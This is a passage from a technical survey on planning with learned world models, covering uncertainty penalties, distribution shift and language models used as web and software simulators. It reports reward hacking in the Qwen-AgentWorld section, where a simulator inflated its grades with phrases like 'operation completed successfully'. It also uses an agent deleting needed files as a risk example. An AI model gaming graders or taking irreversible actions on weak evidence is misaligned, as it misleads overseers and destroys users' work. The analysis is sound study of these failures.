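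Jia and colleagues' results also show that a model may be poor even at ranking plans it is given. For each Metaworld task, they used DINO-WM to choose among 30 stretches of demonstrations. The chosen stretch succeeded in 50% of tasks, compared with 45% for a random one. Averaging the 30 stretches, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 tasks, while the models' choices solved at most 87. The average also moved the object to its goal more often than the models' choices did.

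These experiments suggest that some search usually helps, but not that more search keeps improving real outcomes, as the simple case for low-compute planning assumes. Even on Wall, the plans improved for 11 rounds. Further search helps as long as the real differences between the remaining candidates are larger than the differences in the model's errors about them. After that, the computing is better used to generate good candidates. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) drew candidates from learned skills instead of raw actions and gave every search method 9,000 rollouts. Taking the best of the initial samples was the best method, or nearly the best, on three of four tasks. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) also reports that a robot policy improved when a world model chose among the policy's proposed actions.

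Finding when to stop a search requires knowing what really happened when the plans were executed. All these tests of longer searches used simulated tasks, where a team can return to the same starting state and execute any number of plans. Tian and colleagues could also choose the stopping round for Wall on separate practice problems, and this worked as well as knowing the best round. They suggest about 50 problems for a first test of a planner. With 30 rounds per search, that means executing 1,500 plans, many of which fail. On a real reactor, some of those plans could exceed the pressure limit.

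## Distribution shift: actions and situations the model was not trained on

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a world model learned from and the cases in which a planner uses it. On the shared server, it could arise in at least three ways:

- The plan uses an action that is missing from the data. The administrators have only ever compressed old files, and the agent is considering deleting them.
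- The situation is new, or it has changed since training. The log contains hundreds of harmless deletions, but last month the company announced an audit that needs the old files.
- People adapt to the plan. Colleagues notice that the agent deletes files nobody has opened for 90 days, so they write a script that opens all their files once a month. The date of last use then no longer helps to predict which files they need.

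If the log contains no deletions, the developers can at least notice that this data is missing. The problem is harder to notice after the audit or the script, because the model has plenty of data, but all of it is out of date.

### Short rollouts from real states

Most research concerns new actions. He and colleagues had found the problem in MuZero, whose model was less accurate for actions the agent seldom took. One remedy is to keep imagined experience close to real experience. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced a method called MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which repeats four steps:

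1. Train several models on all the real data so far.
2. Act in the real environment with the current policy, and add the results to the data.
3. Pick recorded states at random and roll out the current policy from each of them for k steps, using a randomly chosen model for each prediction.
4. Improve the policy on these imagined steps.

Because every rollout starts from a real state, the policy can practise the late stages of a task without a long and unreliable rollout from the beginning. Janner and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the real return, which simplifies to

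real return ≥ R_k − 2r_max · [γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ)]

R_k is the return estimated with k-step rollouts, and r_max is the largest reward. ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step under the current policy. Longer rollouts make the estimate depend less on the old policy's behaviour, which shrinks the first term, but they increase the second. One more step improves the guarantee as long as γᵏ ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is half of ε_π and 11 steps if it is nine tenths of ε_π. If ε_m equals ε_π, it is best not to use the model.

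An earlier version of the formula made a worst-case assumption about how quickly a model's error grows as the policy changes, and it always gave a best length of zero. The team then measured this growth and found that error grew more slowly for models trained on more data.

For a simulated one-legged robot, rollouts that grew from one step to 15 during training worked best, and one-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. With a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. Across the tasks, the model tended to underestimate returns, so there was little sign of model exploitation. But MBPO still needs a lot of steps in the environment, and the policy takes many of them before the model is accurate.

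### Penalties and cut-offs

If no further trials are possible, the planner needs some way to tell which predictions to trust. The usual tool is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same kind of data from different random starting points, often with a different sample of the data for each. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where they have to guess. A pessimistic planner then lowers the reward of uncertain steps:

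r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u is the estimated uncertainty, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five models of the server put the risk of deletion at 0%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 11%, and nearly agree about compression. Let u be the standard deviation of their scores, with λ = 1:

| | Scores from the five models | Average | u | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10.0, 8.9, 7.8, 3.4, −2.1 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
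| Compress | 4.6, 4.8, 4.9, 4.7, 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 4.7 |

Without a penalty, the agent deletes the files, which has a true value of −1. The penalty makes it compress them instead, and any λ above about 0.18 would have done the same.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proved that such a penalty can give a guarantee. The argument goes as follows:

1. If the model gives the wrong probabilities for the next state, the resulting error in value is at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the difference d between the real and predicted probabilities, summed over all next states.
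2. A policy's total error is at most the discounted sum of these errors along its rollout in the model.
3. Suppose u is at least as large as d for every state and action. With λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ), the penalty then removes at least as much as the model's errors could have added, so the penalized return never exceeds the real one.

The policy with the best penalized return therefore has a return at least as high as that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the discounted sum of u along π's rollout. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99 and the highest possible return is 100. If u is 0.001 at every step of the rollout of the policy with the highest return, the selected policy's return could still be about 20 lower under this guarantee.

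The weak point is the assumption that u is at least as large as the model's true error for every action, including actions nobody has tried. No one can check this from the data. The practical version of MOPO sets u to the largest noise level that any model in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues admit that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and leave λ for the user to choose.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) cuts rollouts off instead. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. A rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to a state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward from HALT is −100. A MOPO policy can cross a few uncertain steps if the reward beyond them is large enough, but a MOReL rollout cannot reach any reward beyond an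 unknown pair.

MOReL's guarantee also shows what caution can cost. Let T be the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. Apart from smaller terms for the model's remaining errors, the loss is at most

2r_max / (1 − γ) · E[γᵀ]

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, this limit is 1.3 when T is 500 and 73 when T is 100. If the best policy starts with an unfamiliar action, the limit is 200, which is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns.

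In MOReL's theory, a combination of state and action is known only if the model is guaranteed to be accurate there. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, in practice, MOReL treats a combination as unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. This practical test therefore depends on the same unproven link between disagreement and error.

Penalties can work well even so. Yu and colleagues took recordings of simulated robots learning to run forwards and changed the reward, so that one had to jump while running and the other had to run at an angle of 30 degrees:

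| Task | Best recorded episode | Without a penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump while running | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Run at an angle | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |

In both tasks, MOPO did better than anything in its data. But it did badly when trained on another set of recordings, half of them from an expert. On a scale where an expert scores 100, a policy that copied these recordings scored 112, MOPO scored 24, and the same method without a penalty scored 56.

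### Models that agree and are wrong

Four years later, *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cast doubt on the explanation for why these methods work. It replaced the learned model with an exact simulator, which makes every uncertainty penalty zero. The methods failed on most tasks, even though they should have performed better than ever.

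The cause was the short rollouts. Some states can appear only as the last step of a rollout. Training never corrects the estimated values of these states but uses them to update the values of earlier states, so an overestimate spreads backwards and keeps growing. Penalties had been limiting this growth by accident, so their success is weaker evidence than it seemed that disagreement identifies a model's errors.

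More direct tests are also discouraging. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-style world models, each with an ensemble of five predictors, on four simulated bodies and ran 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states. Disagreement among the predictors was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues think that the rollouts drift into familiar regions of the latent space regardless of what the body would actually do. The models also systematically overestimated rewards, probably because most familiar states come from successful behaviour. A planner that penalizes disagreement would penalize the later part of such a rollout no more than a rollout through familiar states.

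Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a similar weakness in models of DINO-WM's design on the block-pushing task. One step ahead, disagreement predicted the error in the block's position fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but this fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step. With actions unlike those in the training data, the error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large as usual, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large.

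If the server's log happens to contain no losses, all five models will estimate the risk as near zero. The penalty will then be near zero too, and the agent will delete the files.

### Too much caution

The opposite failure is to reject every unfamiliar action, including good ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about the second, so an agent with a large enough penalty on uncertainty always plays the first, even if the second pays out every time.

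The paper's method, NEUBAY, has no penalty. It treats each model in the ensemble as a possible world and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. In the slot machine example, this policy tries the second machine briefly and then stays with whichever pays better. On 33 standard datasets, NEUBAY was about as good as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven.

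It also uses much longer rollouts than MBPO, typically 64 to 512 steps, and stops them early when the models' disagreement passes a threshold. The longer rollouts help with the problem that Sims and colleagues found because they reduce the weight of the value estimate at the end. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 95% after five steps but only 8% after 256.

Ni and colleagues are right that pessimism is a poor general rule, especially when the recorded behaviour is bad. Their slot machines favour that view, however, because a bad round loses only one small reward. On the server, the five models' average score was 5.6 for deleting and 4.8 for compressing, so an agent that maximized the average would have deleted the files. That could have destroyed a colleague's work, whereas too much caution would only have wasted some disk space.

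### Repairing the model

Developers can correct a model's errors instead of avoiding the situations where it is wrong. The obvious way is to collect more data from those situations, but this can be expensive or dangerous. Self-driving cars, for instance, need examples of near-crashes.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose using human judgement instead. Few people can demonstrate expert driving, but almost anyone can see that a car should not pass through a wall. RENEW works in rounds:

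1. Find the states where an ensemble disagrees most.
2. Generate several possible next states from each of them.
3. Ask a judge which outcome is the most realistic.
4. Retrain the model to give that outcome a higher probability than the others, and start again.

For outcomes A and B of a single step, the model's predicted chance that the judge prefers A is

P(A preferred) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

where p is the probability the model gives to each outcome. Suppose it gives 0.2 to stopping at a wall and 0.6 to passing through it. It then predicts a 25% chance that the judge will choose stopping. The judge does choose it, and training raises that figure. The question has to be about realism. A judge who was asked which outcome was better for solving a maze might prefer the walk through the wall, and this would make the exploitation worse.

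In tests on ten-by-ten mazes, RENEW used 1,600 judgements to raise the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of judgements about randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. Judgements are a weak source of information, though. A model trained from scratch on judgements needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded moves.

A program that knew the true outcomes supplied all the judgements in these tests, so they don't show whether RENEW works with people, who make mistakes. RENEW also chooses questions on which its models disagree, so the questions will seldom cover an error that all the models share. Finally, it suits errors that a person can see, but a person looking at a predicted list of files can't tell whether a colleague will miss the deleted one.

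### When the world has changed

Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi whose model did not represent a pedestrian trapped under the car, so the car drove on and dragged the person. Here the situation itself was new. Some new situations look unfamiliar, like the edited scenes in which Google DeepMind tested its video simulator of robots, but those that look ordinary are harder to detect.

Khan and Šiljak tested such a case by making the floor slippery in the middle of a run, so that the block kept sliding after a push. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement among the three models fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

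The reason is that the training data contained only one level of friction, and the block moved only while something pushed it. One picture and the next action were therefore nearly enough to predict what would follow, and the models never learned to use the block's motion between pictures. Removing this motion from the input left the predictions about as good as before, even on the slippery floor. Adding more models to the ensemble would not help if they also failed to use this motion.

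The three models received only about 5% as much training as the released DINO-WM, and the test covers one task. But the released model also did not account for the block's motion. Training with many levels of friction, as engineers often do in hand-built simulators, would probably fix this problem, but it would not prepare the model for a change in something the engineers had kept constant.

The gap between each prediction and the next observation did double on the slippery floor. A robot that replans can slow down or ask for help when this gap grows. But the gap can be measured only after the action, which is too late for an action such as deleting a file.

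The more lasting remedy is to keep collecting data with the current planner, as MBPO does. These data cover the situations the planner's choices lead to and reflect the current world. They also show when the model overrates an action, as they did for Sutton's Dyna programs. Old recordings from another policy may not contain that action.

When actions are irreversible, this kind of learning causes permanent losses. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 past deletions went wrong, and that the audit raises the risk to 10%. The agent keeps deleting, logs every result and retrains on the whole log. Its risk estimate passes 4.7%, above which compressing is the better choice, only after about 700 more deletions, 70 of which destroy a file that somebody needed. The agent could give recent records more weight, but its first evidence of the change would still be a lost file, after ten deletions on average.

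### The Lucas critique

Economists encountered the third kind of shift long before anyone trained a neural network to predict video. From the middle of the twentieth century, they built large models of national economies, some with thousands of equations, and fitted them largely to past correlations. Governments could then test policies in these models. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that this was naive because the correlations depend on how people make decisions, and people decide differently when the policy changes. Ragnar Frisch made much the same argument in 1938.

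The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expect:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical economy, people expect 2% inflation for decades, while actual inflation varies between 1% and 3%. A model with the equation unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation fits the data from these years perfectly. The government uses the model to plan, and chooses 6% inflation to bring unemployment down to 3%. This works in the first year because people still expect 2%. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, and inflation is still 6%.

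No test on past data would have revealed the problem. Models fitted to different halves of the record would have agreed exactly, so an ensemble would not have revealed it either. The model was right about the first year, but it failed once a single surprise became a rule that people could learn.

The same distinction matters for an agent that plans one action at a time. The server's agent may be right that deleting one folder tonight will bother nobody. But if it plans the same way every night, it is in effect following a rule, and its colleagues will respond to that rule. Retraining helps only for a while, because the new data show how people responded to the old rule, and they may respond differently once the agent changes its behaviour.

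Lucas's argument suggests modelling whatever stays the same when the policy changes. Rawat notes that in reinforcement learning "model" means the probabilities of the next state and the reward, while in economics it means people's preferences, beliefs and constraints. An economist's model of the server would include colleagues' desire to keep their files and the five minutes it takes to write a script, so it could predict the script before anyone wrote one. But its prediction would only be as good as its assumptions about what people want, which are hard to test with past data.

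### Simulated people

A developer can describe the colleagues and the new deletion rule to a language model and have it write how each colleague would react. This may be a shortcut, because it needs no records of the rule in use and the model can draw on a great deal of text about what people want and how they avoid rules they dislike.

Whether the simulation could guide an untried action depends on what it has predicted correctly before. Matching people's answers to an old survey is weak evidence, because the results may be in the training text and people do not always do what they say they would. Predicting the outcome of a new experiment is better evidence. But most experiments measure a first reaction, and in the inflation example the first reaction was the part the faulty model predicted correctly. A convincing test would compare several possible rules and follow real people long enough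 to see them adapt.

Simulating more people doesn't solve the problem, because they all share the language model's errors, just as the members of an ensemble can share a mistake. If 30% of the colleagues would write the script but the language model's estimate is 12%, a thousand simulated colleagues will yield about 12%, with a standard error of only one percentage point.

Simulated people are more useful for finding reactions that nobody had thought of. If one simulated colleague in a hundred writes a script to keep files looking fresh, the developers can ask their real colleagues about it before the agent deletes anything. A false alarm leads only to a short conversation. If none of the hundred writes such a script, the developers have learned very little about what their real colleagues will do.

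## Language models as simulators of websites, software and households

Language models can also simulate websites, software and household tasks. Given a web page and a click, a language model can describe the page that would follow. The same model can suggest the click and judge the result, so planning needs only one model. Nobody has to train a separate world model, because language models' training data already includes a lot of text about how websites, programs and kitchens work.

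### One model as proposer, simulator and judge

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, the best-known system of this kind, which carries out tasks on websites. Earlier agents searched by actually clicking through a site and going back when a path failed. That works on a test site that researchers can reset, but they can't reset a real shop after an agent submits an order.

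At each step, WebDreamer does the following:

1. GPT-4o looks at a screenshot and suggests several actions.
2. GPT-4o goes over the list and removes actions that are unlikely to help.
3. For each remaining action, GPT-4o describes in words what would change on the page.
4. GPT-4o judges from each description whether the task would be complete (1), on track (0.5) or neither (0). WebDreamer collects several simulations and verdicts for each action and averages the scores.
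5. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the new page and starts again.

In one example, the candidate actions were clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. Clicking "Electronics" scored highest, at 0.8, the score that three verdicts of "complete" and two of "on track" would give.

On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a test on real websites, GPT-4o succeeded in 26% when it acted directly and 37% with WebDreamer. This is an early result, and if the two sets of runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gain would be about −2 to 24 points. WebDreamer also raised success on two other tests, from 20.2% to 25.0% and from 17.6% to 23.6%. The second of these uses test sites that researchers can reset. A search with real clicks on those sites did slightly better than WebDreamer (26.2%) but took more than four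 times as long.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. In longer rollouts, GPT-4o proposed follow-up actions that suited the task even when the page it had just predicted did not offer them. Every rollout then seemed to be going well, so the scores no longer separated good first moves from bad ones. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, describe a related problem, in which an agent generates a false detail and bases later decisions on it. They reduced this problem in four planning tests by adding a small learned transition model.

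Gu and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the actions without simulating them, and this worked only slightly better than acting directly. They concluded that the simulation was crucial. However, leaving out the simulation removes both the prediction and any text about what each action involves.

### Training a model to predict what changes

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could predict web pages without special training. They showed four leading models of the time a page and an action, and asked which of two similar pages came next. The models were right 54.75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. In a second test, GPT-4o had to pick the right action out of ten. Its accuracy rose from 53% with the current page alone to 73% when it also saw the true outcome of each action, which suggests that it could use accurate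 predictions well even though it was poor at making them.

Language models have since improved at this. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites a later result in which models identified the next state more than 75% of the time. The survey also notes that a model without further training is limited by what it already knows about the environment.

Chae and colleagues therefore trained a simulator for their agent, WMA:

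1. A language model wrote 870 tasks for a set of test websites, and GPT-4o-mini attempted them. This gave about 14,000 recorded steps.
2. A program compared the page before and after each step and listed which elements the action had added, deleted or updated.
3. A language model turned each list into a short description.
4. The team trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to write this description from the task, the page and the action.

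A second trained model scored each predicted outcome by how far along the task seemed to be. For example, the sixth step of a successful eight-step recording counts as 0.75.

With GPT-4o as the proposer, WMA raised success on 812 tasks from 12.8% to 16.6%. A smaller experiment, with GPT-4o-mini as the proposer and 200 tasks, compared several simulators:

| Simulator | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
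| GPT-4o-mini, without training | 17.5% |
| Trained to predict the whole next page | 14.5% |
| Trained to predict only the changes | 22.0% |

The untrained simulator did not help here, unlike in WebDreamer, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini is weaker than GPT-4o. Predicting the whole page gave the worst results, probably because most of a page stays the same after a click, so the model mostly copies. The differences are only a few tasks each, so the order is uncertain.

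The trained simulator still made mistakes, and Chae and colleagues sorted 50 of them by type. In 42%, the simulator had invented something, such as a product that the shop did not sell. In 26%, it had misunderstood how part of a page worked, and in another 24%, its prediction was true but too vague to be useful.

Trained simulators are much more accurate in simpler worlds. Li and colleagues report that simulators predict about 99% of single steps correctly in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. About 20,000 recorded episodes were enough to train the ALFWorld simulator, while a simulator of an online shop was still improving at 70,000. Li and colleagues also cite work on decision-relevant error, such as a predicted page that closely matches the real one but lacks the product the agent was looking for.

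### A simulator for seven kinds of software

Other developers use simulated websites to train agents. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains them on imagined browsing sessions, much as Dreamer trains a policy on imagined rollouts. The largest project of this kind is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its two simulators have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters and were trained on more than 10 million recorded sessions with real software.

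Each simulator covers seven domains. To test them, the team recorded what happened when leading models worked in real environments, and had the simulators predict 2,170 of the responses. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real response and graded its format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Domain | What the simulator predicts | Larger Qwen simulator | GPT-5.4 |
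|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The tool's reply | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| Web search | Search results and page contents | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Terminal | The output of a command | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| Software engineering | Files, edits and test results | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| Android | The next screen, as text | about 60 | 60.0 |
| Web browser | The next page, as text | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| Desktop computer | The next screen, as text | 67.9 | 68.6 |
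| Average | | 58.7 | 58.3 |

The Qwen simulator had the highest average of the models tested, but only by half a point, and newer models have come out since. Its training helped the smaller version, which rose from 47.7 to 56.4, more than the larger one, which started at 54.7. Web search was the hardest domain for every model. A simulator can't work out what is on the web today the way it can work out a program's output from its code.

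The training also led to reward hacking. A language model graded the simulator's predictions, and the simulator learned to raise its grades by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully". The team countered this partly by basing a tenth of the reward on automatic checks.

The team then trained agents with 35 billion parameters in simulated environments and tested them on real tasks:

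| Test | Before | After practice in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval (everyday computer work) | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday computer work) | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Tool Decathlon (tasks across 32 applications) | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (tasks with many tool calls) | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | 50.3 |

The quality of the simulator mattered. On the first two tests, practice inside Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, brought almost no improvement. On the next two, it helped little until the team gave the simulator written instructions drawn from recordings of real sessions. The instructions covered details such as what a database contained, who had permission to change it, and which errors the simulator should introduce.

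For WideSearch, the simulator also generated the facts. It simulated a search engine in about 1,000 fictional worlds, such as one with a ranking of smartphones for 2029, so the agent had to search rather than answer from memory. After 60 training steps, this agent scored 50.3, compared with 45.6 for one trained with a real search engine. Details were deliberately left out of the search results, which taught the agent to open the pages and read them.

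All of this is background planning, so these gains do not show whether an agent could use the simulator to choose well between actions at decision time.

The team also trained an agent to make the predictions itself. After a 35-billion-parameter model was trained to predict single responses without using tools, it did better on all seven agent tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6. One task was to set up a mailing list on a mail server. The untrained model predicted that changing the routing rules would be enough and kept trying variations until time ran out. The trained model predicted that the server would reject the address before consulting those rules, so it fixed the list of accepted addresses instead. In a sample of such predictions, the share that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

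### A placebo test for simulations

Chen and Chen tested which part of a simulation helps. They kept a planner like WebDreamer's the same and changed only the note attached to each candidate action. This note is normally the model's prediction of what the action would do, but they also tried filler text, as a placebo, and the true outcome.

Chen and Chen collected 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, where a typical task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. Each decision had four candidate actions. Usually one was the best and two others were possible but worse. The fourth was impossible at that moment, such as taking a cup from a cupboard the agent had already left. A conventional planning program with full knowledge of the house calculated the shortest way to finish after each action, so the researchers could grade every choice exactly. Random choices would be right about 26% of the time.

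The language model rated each candidate from 1 to 9, and the planner took the average rating under the model's own probabilities:

score(a) = Σ r · p(r | history, a, note), for r = 1 to 9

They tested three models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3.8 (27 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). The table shows how often each chose the best action, in percent:

| Note on each candidate | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
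|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Filler text of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The purpose of the action | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its own simulations, swapped between candidates | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The true outcome | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| The true outcome, with newly visible objects hidden | 74.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| The true outcome, with success and failure reversed | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

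The true outcomes raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while the models' own simulations changed it by at most 1.2 points, which could be chance. Swapped or reversed notes clearly reduced accuracy, so the models were not ignoring the notes.

One of Llama's decisions shows how a simulation can mislead. The agent had to look at a CD under a lamp and was standing at a bin with the CD in it. Without notes, Llama correctly gave its highest score, 7.34, to taking the CD. Going to the bin would have done nothing, since the agent was already there. But Llama's simulation described the agent arriving at the bin and finding the CD, which raised that move's score from 6.82 to 7.47 and made it the top choice. When Llama was given the true outcome, "Nothing happens", the move's score fell to 5.04.

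Llama described 86% of the impossible actions as successful, while Qwen and Gemma did so for only about a quarter. However, Qwen and Gemma mostly recognized impossible actions that they would have ranked last anyway. Qwen's simulations caught 84% of the failures in those cases, compared with 62% in the rest. The larger models' simulations therefore mostly repeated information already reflected in their scores.

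### Why the same simulations help over a whole task

Chen and Chen then let the two larger models play 134 new games from start to finish, with up to 40 steps each. At each step the model proposed its own candidates. The table shows the percentage of games that each model solved:

| Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Acting directly, without scoring | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Scoring the candidates without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
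| With the purpose of each action | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| With a reminder of earlier observations | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| With the model's own simulations | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| With true outcomes | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Here the simulations did help, raising Qwen's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as high as with true outcomes. But they were still mostly wrong about where objects were. When Qwen went to a new place because its simulation had put the target object there, the object was there only 32% of the time, though that was twice the rate for first visits without simulations.

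The reminder drew on the agent's past observations and contained no prediction. If a candidate action was to go to the fridge, for example, the reminder repeated what the agent had last seen there or stated that the agent had not been there. Reminders alone produced 8 of the 12 additional games, or two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that simulation helps mainly by connecting each candidate action to information the model already has, so that the model doesn't have to search a long history.

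In one game that fits this explanation well, Qwen had to find a watch. Without notes, it visited shelves 1 to 12, tried two cabinets and the safe, and then visited all 12 shelves again. With simulations, which placed watches in more likely locations, it found one in a drawer, although no simulation had placed a watch there.

Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, however. The prompts included at most the last ten steps, so by the time Qwen returned to the first shelves, its earlier visits were no longer in the prompt. If the reminders covered the whole game, they restored that missing information. An agent with a longer memory might then benefit less from them.

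The results for Gemma are also weaker. Its simulations added 6 points over scoring alone, but scoring had made it worse. Even with true outcomes, Gemma did only as well as when it acted directly. The reminder's effect on Gemma was small enough to be chance, so the two-thirds figure is based only on Qwen, with one attempt at each game.

### When the model decides whether to simulate

In these experiments, the planner attached a note to every candidate and compared the scores. Qian and colleagues instead let the model decide when to consult their exact copy of the environment. These are the average success rates on the game, navigation and robot tasks, with the share of tasks in which each model used the simulator at least once:

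| Model | Without simulator | With simulator | Used it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, and even the two GPT-5 models gained little. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator most and lost the most. Models typically failed by getting stuck in loops or replanning repeatedly without making progress. Results were even worse when Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, since the models still had to decide what to try in the simulator and what to conclude from the results.

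Chae and colleagues also showed GPT-4o the true outcomes of all ten candidate actions, which raised its accuracy by 20 points. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 4 points when it had to decide for itself when to consult Qian and colleagues' simulator. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lay in running the search.

Qian and colleagues did not test Claude or Gemini. Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, which are newer than the models they tested, both chose better when Chen and Chen's planner gave them true outcomes. That result doesn't show how well the two models would use a simulator on their own.

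### New knowledge, or better use of old knowledge?

Simulating the results of its actions can improve a language model's decisions, because the simulation can bring in information from the model's weights or prompt that would otherwise go unused. It adds no new information about the world. The simulation depends only on the weights, the history in the prompt and random sampling, so anything true in it was already in the weights or the prompt, or is there by luck.

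The household games are the best evidence that simulation helps a model use knowledge it already has, since a plain reminder gave Qwen most of the same improvement. An experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* also supports this. Reinforcement learning on terminal predictions alone raised a model's score for predicting search results from 20.2 to 32.0. Practice with terminal commands teaches nothing about the contents of the web, so the model probably learned to reason more carefully about responses in general, or to write them in a form that the grader scored higher.

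Other results show that a simulation can add knowledge if it comes from another model. When Chen and Chen gave Llama the simulations that Qwen had written for the same candidates, Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points, whereas its own simulations had lowered it by 1.2. Llama also chose impossible actions in 12.5% of decisions, down from 20.7%. Qwen's simulations did not help Gemma, which could already judge what was possible about as well as Qwen. Llama's simulations lowered the accuracy of both larger models by about 3 points.

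A simulator adds knowledge only when it contains information the scoring model lacks. A trained simulator like WMA's can, because it was trained on what really happened on the websites. General knowledge about what is possible already helps Qwen and Gemma less, and it will help scoring models less as they improve, but facts about the particular situation remain valuable. In the 572 of 1,590 decisions where the best move was to look somewhere new, true outcomes raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own simulations changed it by between −3.0 and 2.1 points. A larger model might guess better where people keep their mugs, but it would still lack information about what is inside a particular closed cupboard.

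The real outcomes given to a simulator also have to be recent. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8 to propose changes to the way other language models learn. Testing every proposal could have cost more than $16 million, so they had a second language model predict the results, with 100 records of real experiments in its prompt. When these records stayed the same throughout training, the second model's rankings of proposals eventually became worse than random, because training favoured proposals that it overrated. Lin and colleagues therefore regularly tested some of its highest-rated proposals and added the results to the prompt, which largely prevented this decline. On tasks Qwen3.8 had not trained on, its proposals improved conventional language models more than twice as much on average as those of GPT-6-sol, though 39% of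 Qwen3.8's proposals made the models worse.

A failed training run wastes only computing time, but the agent on the shared server can't test deletions by trying them without risking files. It can safely simulate the deletion in words, which may remind it of an email about the audit that it read an hour earlier and had not connected with these files. If no such email is in its history, the agent needs a simulator that reads the live system, or an answer from the colleague who owns the files.

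## Digital twins, hand-built simulators and read-only checks of live systems

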